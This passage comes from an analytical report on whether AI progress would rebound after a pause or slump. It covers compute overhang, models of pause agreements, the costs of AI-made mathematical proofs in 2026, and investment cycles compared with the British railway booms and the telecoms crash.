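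The comparison calls for caution because, as a reader replied on the AI Impacts blog, most technologies may be limited by research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The land speed record fits that explanation, because money for aviation kept improving engines while nobody was racing cars. The historical search is therefore stronger evidence against a full rebound after a long ban than against one after a short ban with chips already on order.

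### Does a rebound make a pause dangerous?

Much of the argument about overhang concerns safety. If two years of progress arrive in a few months, researchers have less time to study each new model and governments less time to respond. AI Impacts thinks time is most useful near the point where models become very dangerous, because researchers can then work with more capable systems and better understand the problem.

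*AI pause will likely backfire*, an online post, lists the risk of a sudden jump among its main objections to pausing. A critic in the replies agrees that pausing and then removing every limit would be risky, but says that nobody proposes this. Supporters want the pause to last until governments set up lasting international rules. The author replies that a temporary ban might never lead to such rules. Both expect a jump if the limits are simply removed, so they disagree mostly about politics.

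A pause could end suddenly if the law behind it expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a scare about a foreign rival. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

A jump in progress would matter more after a long international pause. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the unused compute would make the race that followed much faster and more dangerous. How much this matters depends on how risky AI would have been without the pause. If AI was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster race could add little to the risk. If the risk was 10% because a lack of compute would have prevented runaway progress, the unused compute could remove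 that protection.

The compute that accumulates during a pause can also weaken the agreement to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause while their compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the still-paused leader. After two years, its additional compute would cut that to 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. In the paper's example, monitoring is worth its cost to both sides only until month 19. Halving that cost extends the limit to month 32, still well short of Plan A's five years. These dates depend on assumed values, but the weakening over time follows from the growth of compute.

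However, a rebound isn't necessarily worse than uninterrupted progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In this model, extra compute speeds up research instead of raising capability in one step. A 12-month stop at the beginning delays the end by only about five months, because the laboratory passes through the later stages faster. The same stop at month 12 delays the end by about nine months, because less of the period remains to catch up in.

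In this model, the early stop lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the laboratory waits with a relatively safe system and then spends less time with the dangerous ones. A stop that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory waits with a dangerous system. Both results assume that the danger of building a stronger system depends on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly the laboratory builds it. If haste causes accidents, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit.

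### Restarting gradually

A regulator could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising ceiling on training runs, or safety tests for each large run, instead of a ban that ends on a fixed date. After the one-year ban in the worked example, a ceiling that rose about 6.5-fold a year would let developers use up the surplus hardware over two years.

The regulator could also prevent laboratories from catching up. In Gan's model, a laboratory normally uses half its compute to make models more capable. After a one-year pause, its compute has quadrupled, so it can progress at the original pace with an eighth of the total and use the rest for safety research or customers. The frontier then stays a year behind and never moves faster than it would have without the pause.

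These schemes work only while someone can enforce the ceiling. Under Plan A, if an international deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the compute they had built since signing it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to make that threat credible. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or each could build its data centres in a third country where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. The AI Futures Project considers this less important for a pause within one country, because a pause of about a year would leave much less unused compute.

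## Could costly systems that make scientific discoveries bring faster progress?

Several of the slowdowns described so far would end only if someone paid for much more compute. A scientific discovery by an expensive AI system could persuade funders to do so. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, sometimes at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that the same skill could speed up work in medicine and engineering.

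A costly discovery could lead to faster AI progress in three ways:

- It could persuade funders that more compute buys results, so that they pay for larger training runs.
- The same ability could become cheap within a few years, so that many more people buy it and AI companies earn more.
- The discovery itself could improve chips, power supply or materials, so that each dollar buys more compute.

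All of these matter mainly in an imposed slowdown. A developer that has paused on purpose already has the money and the chips.

### What it costs to solve an open problem

AI companies usually announce a solved problem without saying how many others they tried or what they spent. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe a test designed to avoid this selective reporting. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. For the test, Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems. A human who solved any one of them would be able to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

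Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Whoever pays for a discovery also has to pay for the failures, so the expected cost is much higher than the cost of a successful attempt:

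cost per attempt / chance of success = $300 / 0.03 = $10,000

Adamczewski and Bloom think this price might be modest for an important open problem. The true price could be lower still, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

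The researchers also made less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Much of that money went to 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems. Spending more therefore led to more solutions, but at a higher average cost per solution.

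A better model seems to have helped more. With the same $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all from a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, shows that 17 of the 68 had solutions by the end of that month, many of them from OpenAI's batch. OpenAI may have spent far more than $300 on each problem, so these results can't be attributed to the better model alone.

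If existing models could make the same discoveries when given more time, a company could run them for longer instead of funding a larger training run. The Erdős results suggest that it needs better models, which is a reason to pay for training. But they don't show whether the improvement came from more training compute or from better methods.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The best evidence about the cost of a very large effort comes from a mathematical result in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

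International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI set roughly 10,000 AI agents, copies of an unreleased model, to work on the Navier-Stokes problem. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made a rough estimate from the amount of text the agents produced. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual cost could have been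 higher or lower, because the proof came from a stronger model with no public price. Some news reports, such as Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, give $15 million as the cost of Navier–Stokes alone, but that figure is probably the total for all the problems.

Either sum is tiny for a leading AI company. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $15 million pays for a little over three hours of compute and infrastructure. Companies could therefore keep making such attempts during a slowdown, even on tight budgets. But making discoveries wouldn't by itself require a $140 billion data centre.

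Mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it by 20 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that other researchers had solved two of the prize problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related questions about fluids. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge had been pursuing, partly with OpenAI's own tools (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). OpenAI denies wrongdoing and acknowledges that the two were first on a separate problem.

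The dispute affects how to interpret the price. If people had already found a promising approach, the price of running the agents is only part of what the discovery cost, regardless of who deserves the credit. Axios points out that the dispute may also make researchers wonder whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If they stopped doing so, the companies would lose some of the human guidance that makes such discoveries possible.

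### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof he released is about 17 million lines of Lean.

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose the general direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then produced dozens of steps that surprised him, and he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. One of its suggestions was to chain together a very large number of operations called theta lifts, which stand in for a tool that mathematicians had in a simpler version of the problem but lacked for whole numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted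 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that he used an internal version of Claude and that some of its advances went beyond his command of the mathematics.

His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day of its mass release, and ends on 16 November. One company's discovery may therefore have helped another make a bigger one within six weeks. This is a small example of discoveries speeding up research, so far only in mathematics. Neither Anthropic nor Alpöge has said publicly what the proof cost, so it provides no evidence on cost.

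The checking was unusually fast. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed a statement that the proof was correct. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Other people ran checking programs written in different languages, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have hidden a mistake. By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

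People don't yet understand the proof well enough to reuse its ideas. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. That limits the proof's effect for now, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis was true and had worked out many of its consequences.

The situation may improve quickly. By the end of November, one version had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. thezvi credits Anthropic and Claude with the reduction, while *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) credits a team of mathematicians.

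### Outside mathematics

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Such checking also helped restore some trust after an OpenAI executive's embarrassing claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had only found solutions that people had already published. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions that claim in its report on ten new results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026.

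Lean can check a mathematical proof, but somebody has to make and test a new drug or battery, and often persuade a regulator that it is safe. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be poor at practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

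The main recent claim from biology came in September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, Reuters reported. *The New York Times* then asked in a headline whether the AI had made the discovery on its own. A group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may well be real and useful, but if people had already done much of the laboratory work, it is weak evidence that an AI system can replace years of such work.

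| Result | Reported cost | Who checked it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Erdős problems in the controlled test | $218 and $247, or about $10,000 each with failures | Epoch AI, with Lean | Verified |
| Navier–Stokes | "Millions of dollars"; about $6.5 million at public prices | OpenAI, with Lean; outside mathematicians | Appeared correct in November, full vetting still to come |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | – | Lean for many of them | Mixed |
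| Riemann hypothesis | – | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | Verified; prize undecided |
| Enzyme system | – | – | Credit in dispute |

A discovery in biology can take many years to earn money. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. AI might shorten the search for a promising molecule, but patients in a trial would still need time to respond to it, and slow side effects would take just as long to appear.

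### The price of a million-dollar result after three years

The ability to make a discovery has a limited effect on demand when only one rich company can afford it, but the effect could be much larger once that ability is cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of AI models with their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Better methods accounted for roughly a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers accounted for the rest.

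Suppose that a scientific result costs $1 million today and that its price falls at those rates. After three years it costs

$1,000,000 / 5³ = $8,000, or $1,000,000 / 10³ = $1,000

However, those rates come from a period of rapid progress and may not hold after a slowdown. With flat budgets and methods improving at half their normal speed, as in one case of the one-year ban, the price would fall only about 2.4-fold a year.

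| Years from now | Price falls tenfold a year | Price falls fivefold a year | Price falls 2.4-fold a year, as in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $412,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $170,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $70,000 |

A university department might pay $8,000 for an answer it wanted, but it would think much harder about paying $70,000. The slowdown would therefore weaken a process that might help to end it. It wouldn't stop that process, because even in the last column the price falls by 93% in three years.

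The figures for test questions may not apply directly to discoveries. A test question has a known answer, whereas a researcher who wants a discovery has to pay for failed attempts and may not know which problems the system can solve. Some evidence suggests that once one model has solved a particular problem, others can soon solve it too. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after people used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem, three other model set-ups could sometimes solve it, two of them using models from rival companies. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* cites a report that two models already on sale had reproduced one of OpenAI's August results in ordinary chat windows.

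In these cases, though, people already knew which problems to try. Once someone has found a problem that an AI system can solve, testing other systems on it is cheap, but a laboratory that wants new discoveries still has to pay to search for such problems.

Falling prices also might not bring AI companies more money. If ten customers each buy a result for $1 million, the seller earns $10 million. At $8,000 per result, it needs 1,250 customers to earn as much. That could happen in drug design or engineering, where thousands of companies have problems to solve, but it is much less likely in pure mathematics, which has few customers and small budgets.

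Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. Someone who expects a result to cost $8,000 in three years will pay $1 million now only if having it early is worth the extra $992,000. A drug company racing for a patent might pay that, but a mathematician who is merely curious would probably wait unless a rival was close to the answer.

This makes it harder to recover the money spent on the most capable systems. Followers can sell last year's abilities cheaply, especially if they copied some of them through distillation, so the leader has to earn its money from the newest abilities while few others offer them. Those abilities have remained expensive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. The leader can recover its costs if customers keep wanting what only the best system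 can do, but not if last year's system is good enough for nearly everyone.

### What would a discovery have to earn?

Proofs would earn very little by themselves. The Clay Institute's seven prizes total $7 million, roughly what the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at public prices. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim its prize. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Even selling 1,000 solutions a year at $10,000 each would bring in only $10 million a year.

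If a slowdown began because investors stopped paying for larger systems, scientific discoveries would have to earn very large sums to end it. The training system Nesov projects for 2028 would cost $140 billion. To recover that over five years, its owner would need $28 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity, staff and the next system. The world's best-selling drug in 2024, the cancer medicine Keytruda, brought in about $29.5 billion that year. The AI company would have to own a medicine on that scale outright, and wait for clinical trials to finish before earning anything from it.

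Public research budgets couldn't easily fill the gap. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a little under $50 billion a year for everything it supports. A government could set up a special programme, but it would have to weigh the scientific promise against other uses of public money, and the programme's budget, like the NIH's, would be small compared with private budgets during the boom.

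Discoveries are probably more valuable as advertising. A company that sees an AI system prove a famous theorem may try it on its own problems, which are mostly much more ordinary. thezvi mentions a user who built software over two months with 70 hours of his own screen time. Claude estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. An AI model's estimate of its own usefulness isn't strong evidence, but even a tenth of those savings would matter more to most customers than a mathematical proof.

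The advertising works only if systems that are good at proofs are also good at paid work. Hong's office tests give some reason to doubt this, because some of the models that fell short came from the same families that had been solving open problems. A customer attracted by the Riemann proof might cancel its contract if the system then handled the customer's accounts badly.

### Better chips, power and materials

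A discovery that made computing cheaper would speed up AI whether or not it impressed anyone. The clearest case with a measured commercial value dates from May 2025, when Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* that an AI system of that name had found a better way to assign jobs to the company's computers. The new rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is worth a lot of money to a company with so many data centres, but it contributes very little to AI progress. When compute for the largest training runs grows 3.55-fold a year, it grows by 0.7% every two days.

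Larger discoveries would do more. If AI helped engineers halve the cost of a given amount of compute, a developer with a fixed budget could double the size of its largest run. The frontier would then gain about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, the same one-time gain as if a government matched private spending.

A lasting effect requires continual improvements. Suppose budgets are flat and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, which by the same rough calculation moves the frontier about 4 points a year. If AI discoveries raised the annual improvement to 1.6-fold, the frontier would gain about 5.6 points a year, which is 40% faster but still far below the 15 points a year of the boom. Discoveries would have to make compute 3.55 times cheaper every year to restore the old rate on their own, and no evidence so far suggests that they could.

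Any gains from these discoveries would also take time to arrive. A new material for chips has to work in a laboratory, then in a test factory, and then in millions of identical copies. Given the time needed to upgrade or build a chip factory, a discovery in 2029 might not affect AI training until between 2031 and 2034. A better chip design that existing factories can make, or software that wastes less electricity, could arrive sooner. AI systems that improve AI methods avoid most of these physical delays, so many researchers expect more from them.

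Hardware discoveries could help because they last for decades. Once engineers know how to make a better chip, they can keep making it after public interest in AI has faded. This is probably the slowest way a discovery could help, but it depends least on investor sentiment.

### Did the results change funding?

The historical evidence on whether prestige brings money is mixed. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Winning at Go has no commercial value, so this may be a case of a costly demonstration helping to bring in public money. But the government already had broad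 ambitions in technology and might have written the plan anyway.

AlphaFold is evidence against the idea that scientific discoveries speed up AI development. In 2020 this AI system, also from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Biologists found it useful immediately, and two of its creators shared a Nobel prize for it in 2024. But the large rise in AI investment came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors seem to have cared more about a product that millions of people wanted to use than about the greater scientific achievement.

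The results of 2026 quickly changed what people thought AI would be able to do. The week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in about 2035. Professional-quality forecasters in another survey had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. After the announcement, bettors using real money put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the prize problems, before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. thezvi considers that jump an overreaction.

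An effect on funding is much harder to see. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in the largest such sale on record, and Alpöge published his note the next day. He has suggested that he waited for the launch, so the company raised the money before investors knew about the proof. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were falling towards their $83 launch price that morning, though it is a minor site and its account of the share price deserves some caution. thezvi also describes a sharp fall in the wider market around that time, and President Trump's intervention to return Nvidia's chief executive to his job. With so much else happening, we can't tell from share prices what investors made of the proof.

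A few weeks would be too short to show whether the discoveries increased spending. Companies plan data centres years ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI were rapidly increasing their spending before September. Funding was not short, so there was no slump for the discoveries to reverse. Investors who were already willing to pay for larger systems learned that the systems were improving faster than expected, which might lead to more spending in 2027 or 2028.

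A discovery can also make people more cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, compared the Riemann proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He thinks the methods behind the proof would work on anything a computer can test, including improvements to AI itself. Ten days after the proof, Amodei announced Anthropic's pre-training delay. There is no evidence that the proof caused the delay, but the proof didn't prevent it either.

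If funding had already become scarce, a famous result would most likely help a company raise one more round of money. If that round paid for doubling the size of the largest training run, the frontier would gain about 8 points, the same as from halving the cost of compute. Investors would then want to see customers before paying for the next doubling. A mathematical proof can't attract many customers, but a medicine or a better battery could, although the first sales might come ten years after the discovery.

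## Could economic growth and a new investment cycle restart the growth of compute?

Most of the money for AI comes from companies and investors who expect to earn it back from customers. After a slump, a stronger economy could bring in more customers and let developers raise their budgets without a new discovery or a foreign threat. But economies usually grow by a few percent a year, while spending on the largest training systems grew about 2.5-fold a year during the boom. A rebound in investment could come closer to that pace, though probably not for long.

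### The investment loop

An AI company sells access to its models and spends the revenue and investors' money on chips and data centres. The extra compute lets it train better models and serve more people. Better models attract more customers, whose payments help fund the next round of spending.

At Anthropic, this loop has been running unusually fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, with only 27% going to paying customers and the rest to training, research and free users. So about $2.4 billion of compute brought in $16.3 billion of revenue.

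A company that earns so much from each dollar of compute has good reason to buy more, but its spending can easily exceed its revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent more on compute than in the whole first half and had an operating loss of $567 million (Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*).

The loop slows down if any step weakens. Customers might find last year's models good enough, a memory shortage might keep a company from buying more compute, or more compute might stop producing better models. Economic growth helps mainly with the first problem.

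### Why investment swings more than sales

In a growing industry, investment rises and falls much more than sales do. Economists explain this with the accelerator principle. A company needs equipment in proportion to its sales, so it buys additional equipment only while its sales are rising:

investment = replacement of old equipment + v × (increase in yearly revenue)

Here v is the value of the chips and buildings a company needs for each dollar of yearly revenue. The example in the table is a hypothetical company with v = 3 that replaces a sixth of this equipment every year and starts with yearly revenue of $100 billion. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

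| Year | Revenue growth | Revenue | Replacement | Expansion | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 2 | 10% | 132 | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| 3 | 0% | 132 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| 4 | 20% | 158 | 66 | 79 | 145 |

Revenue never falls in this example, yet investment drops by 40% between the first and third years. When revenue growth returns to 20%, investment more than doubles in a year. If revenue then kept growing at 20%, investment would also grow at 20%, so the surge would not repeat.

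The swings are even wider for equipment that lasts longer. If the company replaced a thirtieth of its equipment each year, investment would fall by 81% between the first and third years. Chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, so AI spending is less likely to collapse completely, as long as companies want to keep the capacity they have. They might not want to after a real slump, and a company with idle chips would use those before ordering new ones, which would delay the rebound.

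### What ordinary growth can do

The effect on compute follows from a simple product:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year. The table combines this with different rates of spending growth and converts the result into points on Epoch AI's index, using the same rough assumption as before, that 3.55-fold growth in compute goes with 15 points a year.

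| Spending | Growth in compute per year | Compute doubles every | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1.40-fold | 25 months | 4.0 |
| Rises 3% a year, with the economy | 1.44-fold | 23 months | 4.3 |
| Rises 10% a year, with a very fast economy | 1.54-fold | 19 months | 5.1 |
| Doubles over two years after a slump | 1.98-fold | 12 months | 8.1 |
| Rises about 2.5-fold a year | 3.55-fold | 7 months | 15 |

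If AI's share of the economy stays the same, normal economic growth adds about a third of a point a year, too little to detect on the index. Growth of 10% a year, which only a few countries have sustained for a decade or more, would add one point a year. A rebound that doubles spending over two years adds about four points a year to the flat case, which is detectable but well below the rate during the boom.

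A return to the old rate requires spending to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which the world economy could not support for long. If the largest technology companies reached $1 trillion of capital spending a year and a slump then halved it to $500 billion, growth at that rate would bring spending to $1.3 trillion after one year, $3.2 trillion after two, $8 trillion after three and $21 trillion after four. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year and invests about a quarter of it, so in the fourth year AI would absorb some 70% of the world's investment.

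A deeper slump allows a longer recovery. If spending fell to $200 billion instead of $500 billion, it could grow at the same rate for one more year, but that extra year would only bring it back to $500 billion.

Faster economic growth would only slightly delay the point at which AI spending reaches its limit. Suppose AI spending can't exceed 5% of world output, initially $6 trillion. Starting from $500 billion, spending would reach that ceiling after about 2.8 years if the economy grows 3% a year and after about three years if it grows 10% a year, so the faster growth would extend the recovery by less than three months.

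### If AI makes the economy grow faster

These calculations treat the economy as separate from AI. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *GATE*, an economic model developed at Epoch AI. In the model, investors put part of the economy's output into compute. More compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the tasks people do at work. This raises output, which leaves more to invest in compute. Increasing investment suddenly costs extra, which limits how fast spending can grow.

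With the model's default settings, economic growth accelerates to several times its present rate well before AI can do every task. Future automation is so valuable in the model that investing trillions of dollars would already have made sense in 2025. Companies invested far less, so either they missed an enormous opportunity or the model is too optimistic.

*GATE* assumes that investors know returns years in advance and invest accordingly. Real investors have to guess, so the model is a poor guide to a slump caused by lost confidence. It also leaves out most of the regulation and slow adoption that could delay the returns. Three of its developers later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

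Other economists expect much less. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total gain in productivity over a decade, too small to matter for compute. His estimate relies on studies of AI systems from 2023 and earlier, and current systems can do far more, so 4.6% is probably too low. But he is still right that AI can excel at a task and add little to the economy if that task makes up a small part of it.

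Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, such as physical construction or care of the sick. As AI makes everything else cheap, those tasks take up more of the economy and slow its overall growth. *GATE* includes bottlenecks of this kind but assumes that enough compute can eventually automate every task, which would remove them. Most of the disagreement about explosive growth is about whether that assumption is right and how soon it would apply.

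There is still little sign of a general boom in productivity. ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* cites Goldman Sachs analysts who found that about two-thirds of executive teams at major American companies discussed AI in their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence of productivity gains. Companies might be becoming more productive without measuring it, but investors can't count on unreported gains.

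In an Epoch AI podcast, apparently from 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman took a position between these extremes and discussed economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. Sevilla thought AI companies could double their revenue every year until 2030, reaching several hundred billion dollars a year, and that this alone might double economic growth from its usual 2%.

The forecast for AI revenue matters much more for compute than the forecast for economic growth. If spending and revenue both doubled every year, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, and the frontier would gain about 12 points a year. If the economy grew 30% a year and AI's share of it stayed constant, the frontier would gain only about 7 points a year. Starting from $200 billion after a slump, AI revenue could double every year for almost five years before it reached 5% of today's world output.

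The best case for this trigger requires AI to take a rapidly growing share of what people and companies spend, which has little to do with a recovery in the wider economy. AI's share could grow that fast in a weak economy if companies used AI to cut costs, and it might not in a strong one.

### Britain's railway booms

Britain built its railways in several bursts of investment with slumps in between. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and paid its shareholders high dividends. In 1836 and 1837 Parliament authorised about 1,500 miles of new lines. Money became scarce in 1837 and share prices fell, but companies finished most of the lines over the next few years, and many of them earned good returns.

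The next railway boom began around 1844, seven years after the first had ended, and grew much larger. In 1846 alone, Parliament passed more than 260 railway acts. Investors could buy a share for a small deposit, and the company then called for the rest as construction went on. Many people had signed up for more than they could pay and had to sell when the calls came. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between their peak in 1845 and 1850.

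Railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, because companies had already committed to the work. Railway investment that year was about 7% of British national output. By 1851 it had fallen by roughly three-quarters. Companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised, but the lines authorised between 1844 and 1846 still added more than 6,000 miles to the network.

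Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* that investors in the 1840s could have worked out from published figures that the railways would not earn enough. They had become complacent because sceptics had given similar warnings during the boom of the 1830s and had mostly been wrong. AI investors have recently had the same experience with warnings about a bubble.

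The public did far better than the shareholders. Passenger journeys more than doubled between 1845 and 1850, and more than doubled again by 1860. The next investment boom came in the early 1860s, about fifteen years after the peak of the mania, and ended with the failure of the London finance house Overend, Gurney in 1866.

The railways therefore recovered once in about seven years and once in about fifteen. The quicker recovery followed a boom whose projects had mostly made money. If that pattern carries over to AI, the length of a slump would depend heavily on whether the data centres of 2026 and 2027 made a profit.

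### The telecoms crash

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies raced to lay optical fibre for the internet. They invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after Congress opened up the industry in 1996. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year. Companies had built for much faster growth, and better equipment also let each fibre carry many times as much data.

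By mid-2002 the industry had lost about $2 trillion in market value and around half a million jobs in the crash. WorldCom, with more than $100 billion in assets, became the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent their customers money to buy equipment, so they lost both the loans and the sales. Global Crossing, which owned an international fibre network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million.

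According to USTelecom, an industry association, capital spending by American broadband providers fell from about $118 billion in 2000 to about $57 billion in 2003. In 2022 it reached $102 billion, the highest level in 21 years but still below the 2000 peak, even without adjusting for inflation.

The fibre itself turned out to be useful. Companies had used only a few percent of it by 2002, and prices for long-distance capacity collapsed. Cheap capacity helped YouTube launch in 2005 and Netflix begin streaming films in 2007. Both services also needed customers with fast home connections, which the long-distance networks had not provided. The leftover capacity was worth little until those connections spread, which took several more years.

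Leftover capacity also helped to keep investment low for so long, since nobody needed to lay new cable while existing cable sat unused. The same could happen with AI: cheap compute from failed companies would help people who wanted to run existing models or start small businesses, but it would also remove the reason to build more. AI use might then grow quickly during years when the frontier hardly advanced.

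### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Spending had still not slumped by the end of November 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the figures for the four largest investors, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

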